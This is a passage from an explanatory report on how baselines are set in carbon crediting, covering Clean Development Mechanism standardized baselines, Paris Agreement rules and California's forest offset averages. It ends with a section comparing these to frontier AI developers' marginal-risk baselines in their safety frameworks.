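The Executive Board eventually credited every HFC-23 plant at a waste rate of no more than 1%, even if its records showed a higher rate. A standardized baseline extends this approach to a whole sector or region. With the baseline set in advance, a wind farm developer no longer has to argue about which power plants its turbines would replace.

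Governments agreed to add standardized baselines to the Clean Development Mechanism at the 2010 climate conference in Cancún. Besides accuracy, UNFCCC's *Standardized Baselines* lists the aims of lower transaction costs, more predictable decisions and easier access for underrepresented regions and project types. A village biogas scheme, for example, could rarely afford the consultants and validators that a large wind farm could.

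### How to set a baseline for a sector

The CDM Executive Board's *Guidelines for the establishment of sector specific standardized baselines*, adopted in July 2011 and amended that November, set out how baselines were proposed and approved. Governments, project developers, industry organisations and accredited observer groups could propose a baseline. Those outside government had to submit theirs through the host country's national authority, the office that also approved the country's CDM projects. The Executive Board then decided whether to approve the proposed baseline.

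The proposer first defined the sector by what it produced, such as clinker, the main ingredient of cement. The area was normally a whole country, or part of one if a fuel such as natural gas was available only in some regions. The proposer then ranked the sector's fuels or technologies from the most to the least carbon-intensive and added up their shares of output. The table shows this for an invented clinker industry.

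| Fuel | Share of output | Cumulative share | CO2 per gigajoule of heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 45% | 45% | 95 kg |
| Fuel oil | 30% | 75% | 77 kg |
| Natural gas | 20% | 95% | 56 kg |
| Waste wood | 5% | 100% | 0 kg |

The Board set interim thresholds of 80% for household energy, isolated power systems and agriculture, and 90% for all other sectors. The cumulative share, counted from coal, passes 90% at natural gas, so gas is the baseline fuel. Waste wood is cleaner than the fuels that make up the first 90%, so a switch to wood counts as additional if wood costs more than those fuels or faces another barrier, and if no enforced law requires the switch. The same ranking therefore determines both the baseline and additionality before any developer applies.

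A plant that switches from coal to wood earns credits for 56 kg per gigajoule, although its emissions fall by 95 kg. With a threshold of 70%, the baseline would be fuel oil and the plant would earn credits for 77 kg. Expensive natural gas would also count as additional. The Board's illustration in the guidelines used 50% for the baseline and 75% for additionality, so the interim thresholds were considerably stricter.

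A strict threshold doesn't prevent all over-crediting. A plant next to a sawmill might have switched to wood anyway because the wood was nearly free, but it would earn the same 56 kg per gigajoule as a plant that needed the money. If the two plants make the same amount of clinker, the total is close to correct, because each 56 kg of false credits at the first plant is partly offset by 39 kg of real reduction that goes uncredited at the second. But plants that would have switched anyway have the most to gain from applying, since the credits are pure profit for them. If most applicants are plants of this kind, even a strict baseline produces too many credits.

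### A worked example for an electricity grid

Electricity is well suited to standardized baselines because all the wind farms on a grid displace power from the same set of plants. The baseline is a grid emission factor, the tonnes of CO2 a project is assumed to avoid for each megawatt-hour it supplies. For grids with good records, the Board's guidelines suggest calculating this factor from the actual emissions of the connected plants instead of ranking technologies.

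Suppose a country's grid has the following plants:

| Plants | Output per year | Emissions per MWh | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydropower dams | 400,000 MWh | 0 t | 0 t |
| Old oil plants | 400,000 MWh | 0.75 t | 300,000 t |
| New gas plants | 200,000 MWh | 0.45 t | 90,000 t |

The Board's calculation tool combines two average emission rates. The operating margin is the average for existing plants that would run less when a wind farm supplies power. It usually excludes dams, which are cheap to run and would operate anyway, so here it is 390,000 ÷ 600,000, or 0.65 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The build margin is the average for plants that the country might no longer need to build. The tool estimates it from the plants most recently added to the grid, here the gas plants, which emit 0.45 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

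For wind and solar projects, the operating margin has a weight of 75% and the build margin 25%:

grid emission factor = 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.60 tonnes per MWh

A wind farm that generates 100,000 megawatt-hours a year would earn 60,000 credits. With the plain average for the whole grid, 0.39 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it would earn only 39,000. The higher figure is reasonable because new wind turbines don't displace hydropower.

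Once a country has an approved grid factor, a developer can no longer raise its claim by assuming that wind replaces only oil. The developer can still overstate its need for credits, because the factor does not measure additionality. If India and China had adopted such factors, the disputes over their wind farms' rates of return would have continued.

The national authority that proposes a factor also has an interest in the result. Perspectives' *Rule consistency of grid emission factors published* (2011), a consultancy's study of factors published by host countries, notes that a higher factor means more credits for every renewable energy project on the grid. An authority that relied on data from a dry year, when oil plants replace lost hydropower, would raise the factor for the whole country. A standardized baseline moves the choice from the developer to a government that may want the same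 outcome, although the Board can check one national factor more thoroughly than hundreds of separate applications.

### Approvals, expiry and use

Between May 2013 and August 2022, the CDM Executive Board approved 47 baselines proposed by host countries. UNFCCC's *Finalized Top-down Standardized Baselines* lists nine more that did not start with a country's proposal.

| Sector | Proposed by countries | Top-down |
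|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 26 | 1 |
| Landfill gas and wastewater | 10 | 0 |
| Charcoal | 4 | 0 |
| Cookstoves | 3 | 7 |
| Rice growing and milling | 3 | 0 |
| Buildings | 1 | 0 |
| Forestry | 0 | 1 |

These counts include some replacements for earlier versions. Most of the countries were small or poor, such as Belize, Rwanda, Grenada and Uganda, and two regional factors covered the power pools of southern and western Africa. China, India and Brazil are absent. Heavy industry is largely absent too, although the Board used clinker as one of its examples for the ranking method. UNFCCC's *Withdrawn Bottom-up Standardized Baselines* lists Ethiopia's proposal for clinker and Colombia's for bricks.

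Developers rarely used the approved baselines. By late 2020, according to UNFCCC's *Revision of the regulatory provisions on standardized baselines*, only five projects and two programmes, which grouped 51 smaller activities, had registered using a standardized baseline to set baseline emissions. The count excludes projects that used one only to show additionality. Uptake was low partly because the Board approved the first standardized baseline after the rush of applications in 2012, so low uptake does not show that the design was bad.

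The records show more clearly that many baselines were not kept up to date. A baseline was normally valid for three years, and the national authority was supposed to submit an update six to nine months before it expired. Of the 48 baselines approved by late 2020, 32 had expired without an update. UNFCCC found that many authorities did not seem "equipped or motivated" to submit one, and that an update might not be worth the effort in a country with few projects.

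Belize's first grid emission factor lapsed in September 2018, according to the CDM Executive Board's list of expired baselines. Its replacement, in UNFCCC's *Grid emission factor for the Belize national power grid* (2021), took effect almost three years later, on 24 August 2021. Uganda's factor lapsed in October 2017, and the next one, in UNFCCC's *Grid emission factor for the national power grid of Uganda* (2022), did not take effect until August 2022.

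These gaps interfered with a rule meant to keep claims low. In its first monitoring period, a project had to compare the versions of the standardized baseline valid on the first and last days and use the one that gave fewer credits. If no version was valid on one of those days, the project could not make the comparison. The UNFCCC also pointed out that developers could control which versions they had to compare, because they chose how long each monitoring period lasted.

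The UNFCCC proposed letting a project that had fixed its baseline at registration keep it until the end of its first crediting period, usually seven years. This is simple, and developers are not to blame when a government fails to update a baseline. But suppose that after three years the country in the example has replaced its oil plants with gas, so the right factor is 0.45. The wind farm would still earn 60,000 credits a year instead of 45,000, an excess of 60,000 credits over the remaining four years.

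Developers could also choose whether to use a standardized baseline, though the UNFCCC counted two whose use was mandatory. Suppose two equally large wind farms on the example grid calculate their own factors from slightly different data and get 0.64 and 0.56. They earn 120,000 credits in total if both use their own figures or both use the standard factor of 0.60. If each can choose, the first will use its own figure and the second the standard one, for a total of 124,000. The choice creates 4,000 extra credits even if both developers calculate honestly and the standard factor is exactly right.

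A compulsory baseline removes that option but may leave others. In California's forest offset programme, for instance, applicants could still choose which land to enrol.

### Positive lists and suppressed demand

A positive list names types of project that count as additional without further testing, provided they meet conditions on technology, size or location. The ranking of fuels produces such a list for one sector, and the mechanism had separate lists for very small projects and small-scale ones. A list makes sense for those projects because an investment analysis for, say, solar panels on ten schools could cost more than the credits are worth, and the regulator loses little if a few such projects would have gone ahead anyway.

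The judgement behind a list can become outdated, though. A regulator could reasonably have put Indian wind farms on a positive list around 2000, but by 2013 many of them clearly did not need credits. Cames and colleagues similarly considered planned projects to distribute efficient bulbs highly unlikely to be additional, because many host countries were already moving away from incandescent ones. The rules for small-scale projects therefore included "graduation" criteria for removing technologies from the list.

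For landfill gas, the Board's guidelines tied additionality to the law. If a country required landfills to destroy 20% of their methane and enforced the rule, only destruction above 20% was additional. If the country did not enforce the rule, all the destruction could earn credits. This baseline reflected what landfills would do without credits, but it gave the government a reason not to enforce the rule, much as credits for HFC-23 gave China a reason not to regulate the gas.

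The mechanism's usual baselines favour places that already emit a lot, which is a problem where poverty suppresses demand. Suppose a poor household burns 20 litres of kerosene a year in one dim lamp, emitting about 50 kg of CO2, and a developer replaces it with a solar lamp. The solar lamp avoids about 50 kg a year relative to the household's actual consumption. If the household could afford more fuel, it might burn 80 litres for adequate light and emit 200 kg. Some of the mechanism's methods allow a baseline that includes this unmet need, and the lamp would then earn credits for 200 kg.

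Supporters can argue that poor households should not get less help because they are poor, and that their energy use will rise as incomes grow. A baseline of 50 kg might make the project too small to finance, leaving the household to buy more kerosene later. But for now, 150 kg of the claimed reduction is CO2 the household would not have emitted, so a buyer that uses those credits as offsets adds 150 kg of CO2 to the atmosphere. Government aid could support the household without this side effect, since nobody would use the aid to justify other emissions.

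### The default values for cookstoves

Cookstove projects hand out stoves that burn less wood. To calculate credits, a developer needs to know how much wood each household used before, how much it saves, and whether the wood came from a forest that grows back. If the trees regrow as fast as people cut them, they reabsorb the CO2, and saving wood makes little difference to the climate. The mechanism therefore multiplies the savings by the fraction of non-renewable biomass, which is the share of firewood that people harvest beyond what the forest can replace.

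Suppose a stove saves a household 1.5 tonnes of wood a year, and burning a tonne of wood releases 1.7 tonnes of CO2. The stove then avoids about 2.55 tonnes of CO2 from burning wood. If 90% of the wood is non-renewable, the stove earns 2.3 credits a year, but if only 30% is, it earns about 0.8. A developer can weigh a household's firewood but has little chance of measuring forest growth across a whole country, so the non-renewable share is an obvious candidate for a standard figure set by a regulator.

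In December 2020 the Board approved a cookstove baseline for Myanmar that included both household wood consumption and the share of that wood that is non-renewable. Any error in a standard figure affects every project that uses it. For example, if a country's default non-renewable share is 90% and the true share is 30%, about two of every three credits from its stove projects represent no real reduction, even if every developer reports honestly.

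Cames and colleagues concluded in 2016 that cookstove projects probably overestimated their reductions considerably, because of several unrealistic assumptions and default values. A 2024 study in Nature Sustainability, cited in UA.News' *COP31 draft decision calls for review of UN carbon market rules*, found that such projects may have received about ten times as many credits as they should have. The wood share is only one possible cause, because developers also estimate how often people use the new stoves, and many households keep cooking on the old one too.

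The correction was slow. Before its meeting in March 2022, the Board had asked its staff and expert panel to update default factors found "not conservative", meaning likely to produce too many credits, according to UNFCCC's *TOOL XX* (2022). The task then passed to the Supervisory Body, which runs the Paris Agreement mechanism that replaces the Clean Development Mechanism. The Supervisory Body decided to bring earlier cookstove projects in line with the latest data, according to EnviroNews Nigeria. In May 2026 it adopted a new tool for calculating the non-renewable share but asked for more detailed country values, according to Carbon Pulse's *Article 6 authority adopts new clean cooking fNRB tool* (2026).

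A cookstove programme in Myanmar received the new mechanism's first credits in February 2026. *130 civil society groups urge UN to suspend first carbon credits* (Down To Earth, October 2026) reports that at least 130 groups signed a letter asking the Supervisory Body to suspend the credits. The groups cited analyses estimating that the programme had received 14 times too many credits under the old rules and seven times too many under the new ones. If both estimates are right and refer to the same stoves, the new rules halved the number of credits, but most of the remaining credits were still unjustified. The groups chose which analyses to cite, and they also oppose the project because of human rights concerns and possible benefits to Myanmar's military.

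### Baselines below business as usual

Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty of 2015, created the new mechanism. Unlike before, countries that host projects have emissions pledges of their own. A country that sells a reduction abroad can't also count it towards its own pledge. If it sells 50,000 credits for a project that cut emissions by only 20,000 tonnes, it has to make up the other 30,000 tonnes with cuts elsewhere. Cames and colleagues expected this to make countries with ambitious, economy-wide pledges more careful about which credits they sold. A country with a weak pledge has little reason to be careful, so the new mechanism also needs strict rules for baselines.

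UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, a Paris Agreement standard that took effect on 16 May 2025, requires the baseline to be lower than a cautious estimate of business as usual, the emissions level that would be plausible without the project. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, credits used as offsets produced no net reduction in emissions, even if the baseline was perfect. When the baseline is below business as usual, part of the reduction earns no credits and so can't be used to offset emissions. The gap also provides a margin for error.

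Whoever proposes a crediting method has to choose and justify one of three starting points:

- the emissions of the best available technology, meaning the cleanest one that is available in the area, affordable and environmentally sound
- the average emissions of the best performers producing a similar output, taken from at most the cleanest 20% of the sector
- the actual or historical emissions of the site or activity, which the method may use where data on similar activities are scarce

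A baseline based on historical emissions must be cut in the first year by the margin of uncertainty in the estimate or by 10% of the expected reduction, whichever is larger. Baselines based on the best technology or the best performers are already demanding and need no initial cut. After the first year, a baseline normally has to fall every year by at least 1% of its first-year value, although a method may make the cuts in steps of up to three years. The Supervisory Body can exempt best-technology and best-performer baselines from the annual cuts, for example where the cuts would leave no reduction to credit.

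The table applies the minimum cuts to two invented factories. Each historically emitted 100,000 tonnes a year, and the uncertainty is no more than 1%. Factory A cuts its emissions to 60,000 tonnes and factory B to 90,000. The 1% is taken from the original 100,000 tonnes.

| | Real reduction per year | Credits in year 1 | Credits in year 5 | Credits in year 10 | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
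| Factory A | 40,000 t | 36,000 | 32,000 | 27,000 | 315,000 |
| Factory B | 10,000 t | 9,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 45,000 |

Over ten years, factory A earns credits for 79% of its reduction and factory B for 45%. The yearly cut depends on the size of the baseline, so a project that makes a small improvement to a large source loses a much larger share of its credits than one that removes most of the emissions.

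The developer must also estimate business as usual separately and keep the baseline below it. If a new efficiency law would have brought factory A's emissions down to 85,000 tonnes by year 5, its 92,000-tonne baseline for that year would no longer be allowed. When reporting the project's results, the developer repeats the comparison for each year and must use the business-as-usual figure if it is lower than the adjusted baseline.

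This estimate must include all policies in force or due to start during the project's crediting period, unless they rely on the mechanism. The old Board's E+/E- rule allowed developers to ignore subsidies for clean power. Under the new rule, a subsidy that makes wind farms profitable counts, so the farms may earn no credits. A government that wants credits then has a reason to delay the subsidy, which is the problem the old rule was supposed to solve. However, the government's own climate pledge now gives it a reason to go ahead. The standard also assumes that laws are enforced, with some allowance for differences between countries, so failing to inspect landfills should no longer raise the baseline.

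Standardized baselines remain part of the system under the Paris Agreement. UNFCCC's *Guidelines for the implementation of methodological principles, approaches and methods* quotes the governing rules, which let a host country develop one for the Supervisory Body's approval or ask the Supervisory Body to develop it. The 2025 standard encourages standardized baselines because a project-by-project approach can lead to "selection bias" and exaggerated baselines. Under the standard, a standardized baseline is mandatory only if the document that creates it requires its use. Otherwise, developers can compare it with their own calculation.

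### Objections and the position in late 2026

Martin Hession, who chairs the Supervisory Body, called the new standards on baselines and additionality "quite radical and different" in Manila Bulletin's *Justification sought on UN body's emissions baseline adjustment* (2025). Before the baseline standard took effect, Carbon Market Watch objected in *CMW inputs to SBM on the Baseline standard* (2025) that the proposed 1% annual reduction in baselines had no clear basis and could be too low. For example, if a country's sector were 95% decarbonised by 2040, there would be little left to credit, and a baseline falling by only 1% a year might be far above the sector's real emissions.

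Carbon Market Watch pointed to an alternative from Perspectives, in which the baseline falls in a straight line to zero by the host country's net-zero target year. If that year is 2050 and factory A starts in 2026, its baseline would fall by about 4,200 tonnes a year instead of 1,000. Leaving aside the initial cut, the baseline would be 62,500 tonnes in the tenth year, and factory A would earn 2,500 credits that year instead of 27,000. This method ties the rate to a published target instead of an unexplained percentage. However, a country could raise its factories' baselines by choosing a later target, so Perspectives would set a latest allowed year.

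Developers and many host countries object that the rules are already too strict. India, China, Saudi Arabia and their negotiating group argued at the 2026 climate conference in Antalya that the combined requirements could make projects hard to carry out, according to UA.News, which cited Climate Home News. The least developed and landlocked countries agreed. Industry representatives said the cautious assumptions would systematically undercount credits and leave projects underfunded. Cookstove developers also objected to the Supervisory Body's October requirement that they set aside some credits in case the forests they claimed to protect later burned or were felled. The Supervisory Body had refused a request for an exemption, which the UN Environment Programme and others had supported.

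The complaint about combined cuts is partly justified. Each cautious assumption may be reasonable by itself, but a developer has to apply the uncertainty discount, the yearly cut, the comparison with business as usual and sometimes the forest reserve to the same project. Projects that depend on the credits are the most likely to drop out, while a wind farm that would be profitable without them can go ahead however few it receives. Strict baselines therefore reduce the number of false credits per project but may raise the share of projects that were never additional, and they can't replace a good additionality test.

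On the other hand, developers would benefit from looser rules whether or not the current ones are too strict, and the cookstove record suggests that the old defaults were far too generous to them. The first draft decision in Antalya included a request for the Supervisory Body to assess how its cautious assumptions together affect the number, cost and price of credits, to prevent an "excessive accumulation of conservative adjustments". The European Union, Switzerland and Senegal opposed any assessment of projects' profitability and any weakening of the standards.

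There is little evidence yet of how the new baselines perform. The Supervisory Body adopted its first method under the new rules, for landfill gas, in late 2025, and developers could submit new projects from January 2026 (Carbon Mechanisms, *Key Outcomes of 19th Meeting of the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body*). Governments gave projects from the old mechanism until 30 June 2026 to apply for a transfer (Mayer Brown, *COP30 Approves Key Decisions On Paris Agreement Market Mechanisms*, 2025). The Myanmar stoves are one of these older projects, so their disputed credits test how the Supervisory Body handles inherited claims more than they test the 2025 baseline standard. That standard covered only single projects at first. A July 2026 draft of UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies* would extend it to programmes that group many small activities, the form most cookstove projects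 take.

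## California's regional baselines for forest offsets

Most developers under the Clean Development Mechanism could choose between a standardized baseline and their own calculation, but forest owners in California's offset programme have less freedom. The state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), calculates the average carbon per acre for each region and group of tree species. An owner whose forest holds more than that average may not claim a baseline below it.

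California's cap-and-trade programme covers about 75% of the state's emissions. Companies in the programme must hand over a permit, or allowance, for each tonne they emit, but can use offset credits for a small part of the total. CARB's *California's Compliance Offset Program* (2021) gives the limit as 8% for emissions up to 2020 and 6% from 2026 to 2030. By October 2021 CARB had issued more than 229 million credits, over 187 million of them to forest projects, some as far away as Alaska and Maine. CARB does not subtract the credits from the state's emissions inventory, but a false credit still lets a refinery emit one more tonne.

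### How forest owners earn credits

Most forest credits go to "improved forest management" projects, in which owners promise to keep more carbon in an existing forest, for example by waiting longer between harvests. The owner first measures how much carbon the forest holds. It then models how it could manage the land over the next 100 years without credits, and calculates the average carbon the forest would hold in that scenario. Leaving aside some deductions, the credits it earns at the start are:

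upfront credits = carbon held at the start − average carbon in the baseline scenario

The baseline for a California forest offset measures carbon stored in trees instead of carbon emitted, so a lower baseline produces a larger claim. An owner would get the largest claim by saying that it would otherwise cut down all its trees.

CARB's rules limit such claims. The baseline harvest must be legal and financially feasible, though the owner does not have to show that it intended to harvest. The baseline scenario's average carbon also may not fall below "common practice", which CARB's *Compliance Offset Protocol U.S. Forest Projects* (2015) defines as the average carbon in living trees on private land in the same assessment area. An assessment area is a group of forest types within a region, and CARB calculates the average for each area from sample plots measured by the US Forest Service.

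The regional average is formally only a floor under the owner's own baseline, but Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found in *Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* that 89% of the projects they analysed had baselines within 5% of it. The documents for one project describe using an optimisation method to bring the modelled harvest as close to the floor as possible. CARB's average therefore determined the number of upfront credits for nearly every project.

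### Adverse selection

Suppose a region has equal areas of dry pine forest, which holds 60 tonnes of CO2 per acre, and wet fir forest, which holds 140. The regional average is 100. A fir owner with no plans to log applies to the programme and earns 40 credits per acre without changing anything. An owner with 10,000 acres can sell 400,000 credits, which allow the buyers to emit 400,000 more tonnes.

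A pine owner whose forest is 40 tonnes below the average earns no upfront credits, but owes none either and can stay out. If CARB enrolled every forest and charged the pine owners for their shortfall, the two errors would cancel. Because enrolment is voluntary, only the errors that favour owners enter the programme.

Economists call this adverse selection. Participants know more about their own situation than the rule-makers do, and those the rules treat too generously have the most reason to join.

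Adverse selection differs from the baseline inflation at the HFC-23 plants because the fir owner can't change the regional average and doesn't need to exaggerate anything. An auditor could check the owner's tree measurements, the average and the subtraction without finding a mistake. The owner may not even realise that the average is too low for its forest, and Badgley and colleagues stress in their plain-language summary, *Systematic over-crediting of forest offsets* (2021), that their findings do not depend on anyone's intentions. CARB had removed owners' discretion over the average, but they could still choose whether to enter their forests for comparison with it.

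Of the 74 improved forest management projects that CARB had credited by September 2020, 72 started with more carbon than the regional average. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, but so would a programme that worked as intended, because upfront credits are meant to protect unusually dense forests from logging. If the fir owner had really planned to log down to 100 tonnes, the 40 credits per acre would be genuine. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers needed to know whether the project forests were dense for their type or simply belonged to a dense type.

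### Rebuilding the averages from finer data

Badgley and colleagues copied each project's details, including its mix of tree species, from public reports. They had enough data for 65 projects, which had earned 102.1 million upfront credits, about half of all credits in California's offset programme. Using CARB's method, they almost exactly reproduced the credits that projects had received and came close to CARB's regional averages, so differences in arithmetic don't explain their results.

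The researchers then calculated new averages. They used an algorithm trained on the Forest Service's plots to match each project's species to the most similar forest types, and averaged only the plots of those types in the same region. They recalculated each project's credits on the assumption that its owner would have set its baseline at the new average, as nearly all owners had done with the old one.

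The recalculation gave 30.0 million fewer credits, a reduction of 29.4%. The 90% confidence interval runs from 20.5 to 38.6 million, or 20.1% to 37.8%. At the market price of $13.67 per credit, the excess credits were worth about $410 million.

The pattern was clearest in the Southern Cascades, a region that stretches inland from the Pacific coast and had more projects than any other. CARB's average for its mixed conifer forests combined three smaller areas:

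| Area | Average CO2 per acre | Difference from CARB's average of 121.8 t |
|---|---|---|
| Wet western area | 150.5 t | +28.7 t |
| Drier area (M261A) | 120.6 t | −1.2 t |
| Driest area (M261D) | 100.6 t | −21.2 t |

An ordinary forest in the western area was 28.7 tonnes per acre above the baseline before its owner did anything, and the region's projects clustered there. CARB's rules stated that merging areas would not change an average by more than 10%, but it changed the western area's average by 19%.

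In a cruder failure, the rules let the owner of a New Mexico project enrol it as pinyon and juniper woodland, though it consisted mainly of Douglas fir and ponderosa pine. The 2011 and 2014 rules listed the average carbon for that woodland as zero, and the project earned 4.4 million upfront credits. It held less carbon than the average for forests of its own species, and the researchers concluded that none of its credits were justified.

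CARB's averages were sometimes too high. Three projects on the northern California coast contained a lot of tanoak, and tanoak forests hold less carbon than the redwood and Douglas fir forests that dominate CARB's average there. The recalculation therefore gave these projects more credits. The researchers doubted that the projects deserved all of the extra credits, because past logging may have removed the more valuable conifers and left the tanoak, and the conifers will probably grow back.

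The tanoak projects also show that the new averages are still baselines that depend on how researchers group the trees. The confidence interval covers the sampling error in the Forest Service's plots, but not the possibility that another grouping would have been better. The total could also be wrong about what owners would have done without credits. If some would not have logged at all, even their remaining credits were false. If others would have logged below the average for their species, the researchers counted some genuine credits as excess. Badgley and colleagues accept that some owners might have logged that heavily, but consider it implausible that nearly all of them would have.

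### CARB's reply

CARB rejected the study, arguing that the new averages could be very uncertain because they used fewer plots, and that the researchers' choice of plots might have biased the results. It also objected that they had considered only the regional average, ignoring the legal and financial limits on each owner's harvest and the difference between productive and poor land. In a letter to ProPublica, CARB said there was not "a single grain of proof" of cheating. The journalists replied in *The California Air Resources Board Challenges Our Carbon Credits Investigations. We Respond* that they had never used that word, and had reported that the rules allowed these practices.

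The objection about uncertainty is partly valid for individual projects. In Alaska, where the Forest Service has few plots, the estimate for one Sitka spruce project ranges from 8.4% too few credits to 36.7% too many. But the researchers published these ranges, and even the low end of their estimated total is 20.5 million excess credits. A smaller sample is also not necessarily less precise, because forests of the same type vary less than a mixture of pine and fir.

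The legal and financial limits matter less than CARB suggested. They can prevent an owner from claiming a baseline as low as the average, but nearly all owners had shown that they could harvest down to the average within those limits. A higher average would have made the same limits easier to meet. CARB could have tested its point about productive land by repeating the calculation, but CarbonPlan's *November 2022 workshop on the forest carbon offsets program* (2022), a letter from the research group behind the study, reports that CARB staff had produced no quantitative critique in the twenty months since receiving a draft of the study.

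The Climate Trust's *CARB forest offset crediting is conservative* (2022), published after the workshop, made a more general defence based on CARB's deductions. Projects typically put 17% to 19% of their credits into a reserve against fire, disease and other losses, and CARB makes further deductions for leakage and measurement error. These deductions reduce the number of credits that reach the market, but they cover risks other than errors in the regional averages. The reserve held 24.6 million credits in October 2020, less than the 30.0 million that the researchers considered excess. Using it to make up for the wrong averages would have left nothing to cover fires and other losses.

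Pacific Forest Trust's *“Massive Over-Crediting” of California’s forest offsets?* (2021) defended the regional average because it stops owners from earning credits for not depleting their forests below the level of their neighbours' forests. The trust has developed projects in the programme, but its argument is sound on this point, since without a floor an owner could claim that it would otherwise have cleared its forest. The disagreement is about which forests count as neighbours. In the Southern Cascades, the neighbours included forests in a much drier climate.

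At the 2022 workshop, CARB's staff conceded that "regional averages will never represent every location accurately", but treated this as a limitation of any method. However, even an average that is exactly right for the region can produce too many credits, because forest owners decide whether to apply.

Some people in the industry agreed with the critics. CarbonPlan's letter cites Zack Parisa, head of the forest data company SilviaTerra, who said he had stopped advising project developers after seeing them game the system, including by cherry-picking land. Jim Hourdequin, chief executive of the timber company Lyme Timber, called the harvest reductions "largely theoretical" and said many enrolled owners would find it hard to log down to the average.

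### Evidence from the forests

*Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits* (Coffield, Vo and colleagues, 2022) later used satellite data to compare projects in California with similar forests outside the programme. Carbon was not increasing faster at the 37 project sites than in the comparison forests, and timber companies were not logging less than before. Three of the researchers had also worked on the over-crediting study, so the two studies were not entirely independent.

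Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) reviewed a wider set of evidence in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* and found no statistically significant reductions from improved forest management. They report that one of the studies, by Stapp and colleagues, compared 90 US projects with control land over the projects' first five years and found no significant evidence of additionality overall.

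Owners must maintain these forests for a century, so a real benefit may be too small to detect after five years. But CARB issued most of the credits at the start, for avoiding logging that owners said they would otherwise do. If similar forests without credits lost no more carbon than the projects did, that logging was probably not about to happen.

### Finer averages and the rule changes

CARB could reduce adverse selection by using finer averages. In the invented region, separate baselines of 60 tonnes per acre for pine and 140 for fir would eliminate the typical fir owner's 40 credits per acre. But if fir forests range from 120 tonnes on poor soil to 160 on good soil, an owner with 160 would still earn 20 credits per acre for doing nothing, down from 60 under the old baseline. A common baseline for AI risk could allow similar adverse selection if developers chose which models to compare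 with it.

Finer averages also require more data. CARB based more than 9.5 million upfront credits in one part of Alaska on just 79 plots, and splitting these by species would leave few for each type. Badgley and colleagues suggest excluding forests without enough comparable plots, or reducing every project's credits by the amount of adverse selection that CARB expects. They also want CARB to watch where projects cluster so it can correct an average before issuing millions of credits. CarbonPlan warns that cheap aerial surveys could make such monitoring more urgent, because developers could use them to find forests just above the average.

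California has been slow to act. In 2021 CARB expected to update the forest rules after finishing its 2022 climate plan. A bill that would have forced a review passed the state Senate but fell seven votes short in the Assembly. In a Climate Center webinar, Mason (2026) complained that the rules had gone a decade without a scientific update. In November 2025 CARB (2025) told auditors to recheck each project's baseline, including the regional average, during the project's second full audit. The 2015 rules allow corrections for errors above 5%. Auditors can use this recheck to find owners who used the wrong average, but it can't reveal whether the average itself suits the forest.

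Amendments CARB adopted in May 2026 changed the wider programme but not the offset rules, according to VERA (2026), a coalition of companies that includes offset developers. A state law, SB 840, requires CARB to report to the legislature on offsets by 31 December 2026 and to update all its offset rules by 1 January 2029. CARB (2026) planned a workshop for summer 2026 to begin that work.

Washington State amended its forest rules sooner, in June 2026, to suit local forests better and make it easier for small landowners to take part (Washington Department of Ecology, *Chapter 173-446 WAC*, 2026). It had originally adopted California's forest rules unchanged, despite 28 comments asking for changes to the offset rules (Washington Department of Ecology, 2026).

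A 2025 law, AB 1207, also brings offsets within California's budget of emission allowances, as CFCC (2026) notes in comments on the amendments. If CARB removes one allowance for each credit that companies use, a false credit will no longer raise the total emissions allowed under the cap. Companies would still be paying fir owners for carbon that was never at risk, and would have fewer allowances to share.

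## How frontier AI developers choose their own baselines

Forest owners in California decide whether to enrol, but the state calculates the average that limits their claims. Frontier AI developers face no such limit. Each developer chooses its own baseline, compares its model with that baseline and decides whether the difference is acceptable.

Developers explain their choice of baseline in safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply to a model that has them. Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring accounts for misuse, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a framework, according to Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly,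 to competitors' models as a baseline.

### Why developers report marginal risk

Suppose a developer's new model can explain how a well-known computer virus works, but security firms published the same explanation years ago. Criminals will attack some hospitals with that virus next year whether or not the developer releases the model. An absolute estimate would include all those attacks, but it wouldn't help the developer decide whether to release the model, because withholding it would prevent none of them. The marginal estimate would be close to zero, which is the correct measure of the release's effect.

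Safeguards also make models less useful to legitimate users. A model that refuses to discuss the virus also refuses the hospital's security staff, and if criminals can find the explanation elsewhere, the refusal protects nobody. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the same reasoning to decide which risks belong in a safety framework. One of its criteria is that the model must be more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

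Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk. Tests that compare volunteers with and without access to a model can show which of two models helps attackers more, even if nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe.

Broekhoff's objection to notional claims follows the same logic. An insulation maker prevents few emissions if a rival would have supplied the same foam, and an AI developer adds little risk if a rival already gives attackers the same help. This strict comparison reduces the benefit the insulation maker can claim, but it also reduces the harm the developer has to report, so developers have good reason to favor it.

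### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

The apparent size of the difference depends on what the developer assumes is already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper by Alaga and Chen (2025), separates pre-AI baselines, such as a world with only the technology of 2023, from post-AI baselines, which include the most dangerous models already available.

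A developer can measure how much its model has changed the world relative to a fixed pre-AI baseline, or use a post-AI baseline to measure what the model adds beyond its rivals' models. Both measurements are useful, but readers need to know which one the developer has made. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

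Williams and colleagues quote two frameworks from February 2025 whose baselines may differ. Amazon considers whether a model provides help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools", and gives internet search as an example. Microsoft's comparison explicitly includes AI models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon's wording leaves unclear whether "existing tools" includes such models. If it excludes them, Amazon might find a large added risk and Microsoft none from the same test results on the same model; otherwise, the two would agree.

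OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union, uses both dated and undated baselines. It sorts most risks into three tiers. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with "tools available in 2021". That baseline predates the first widely used AI chatbots.

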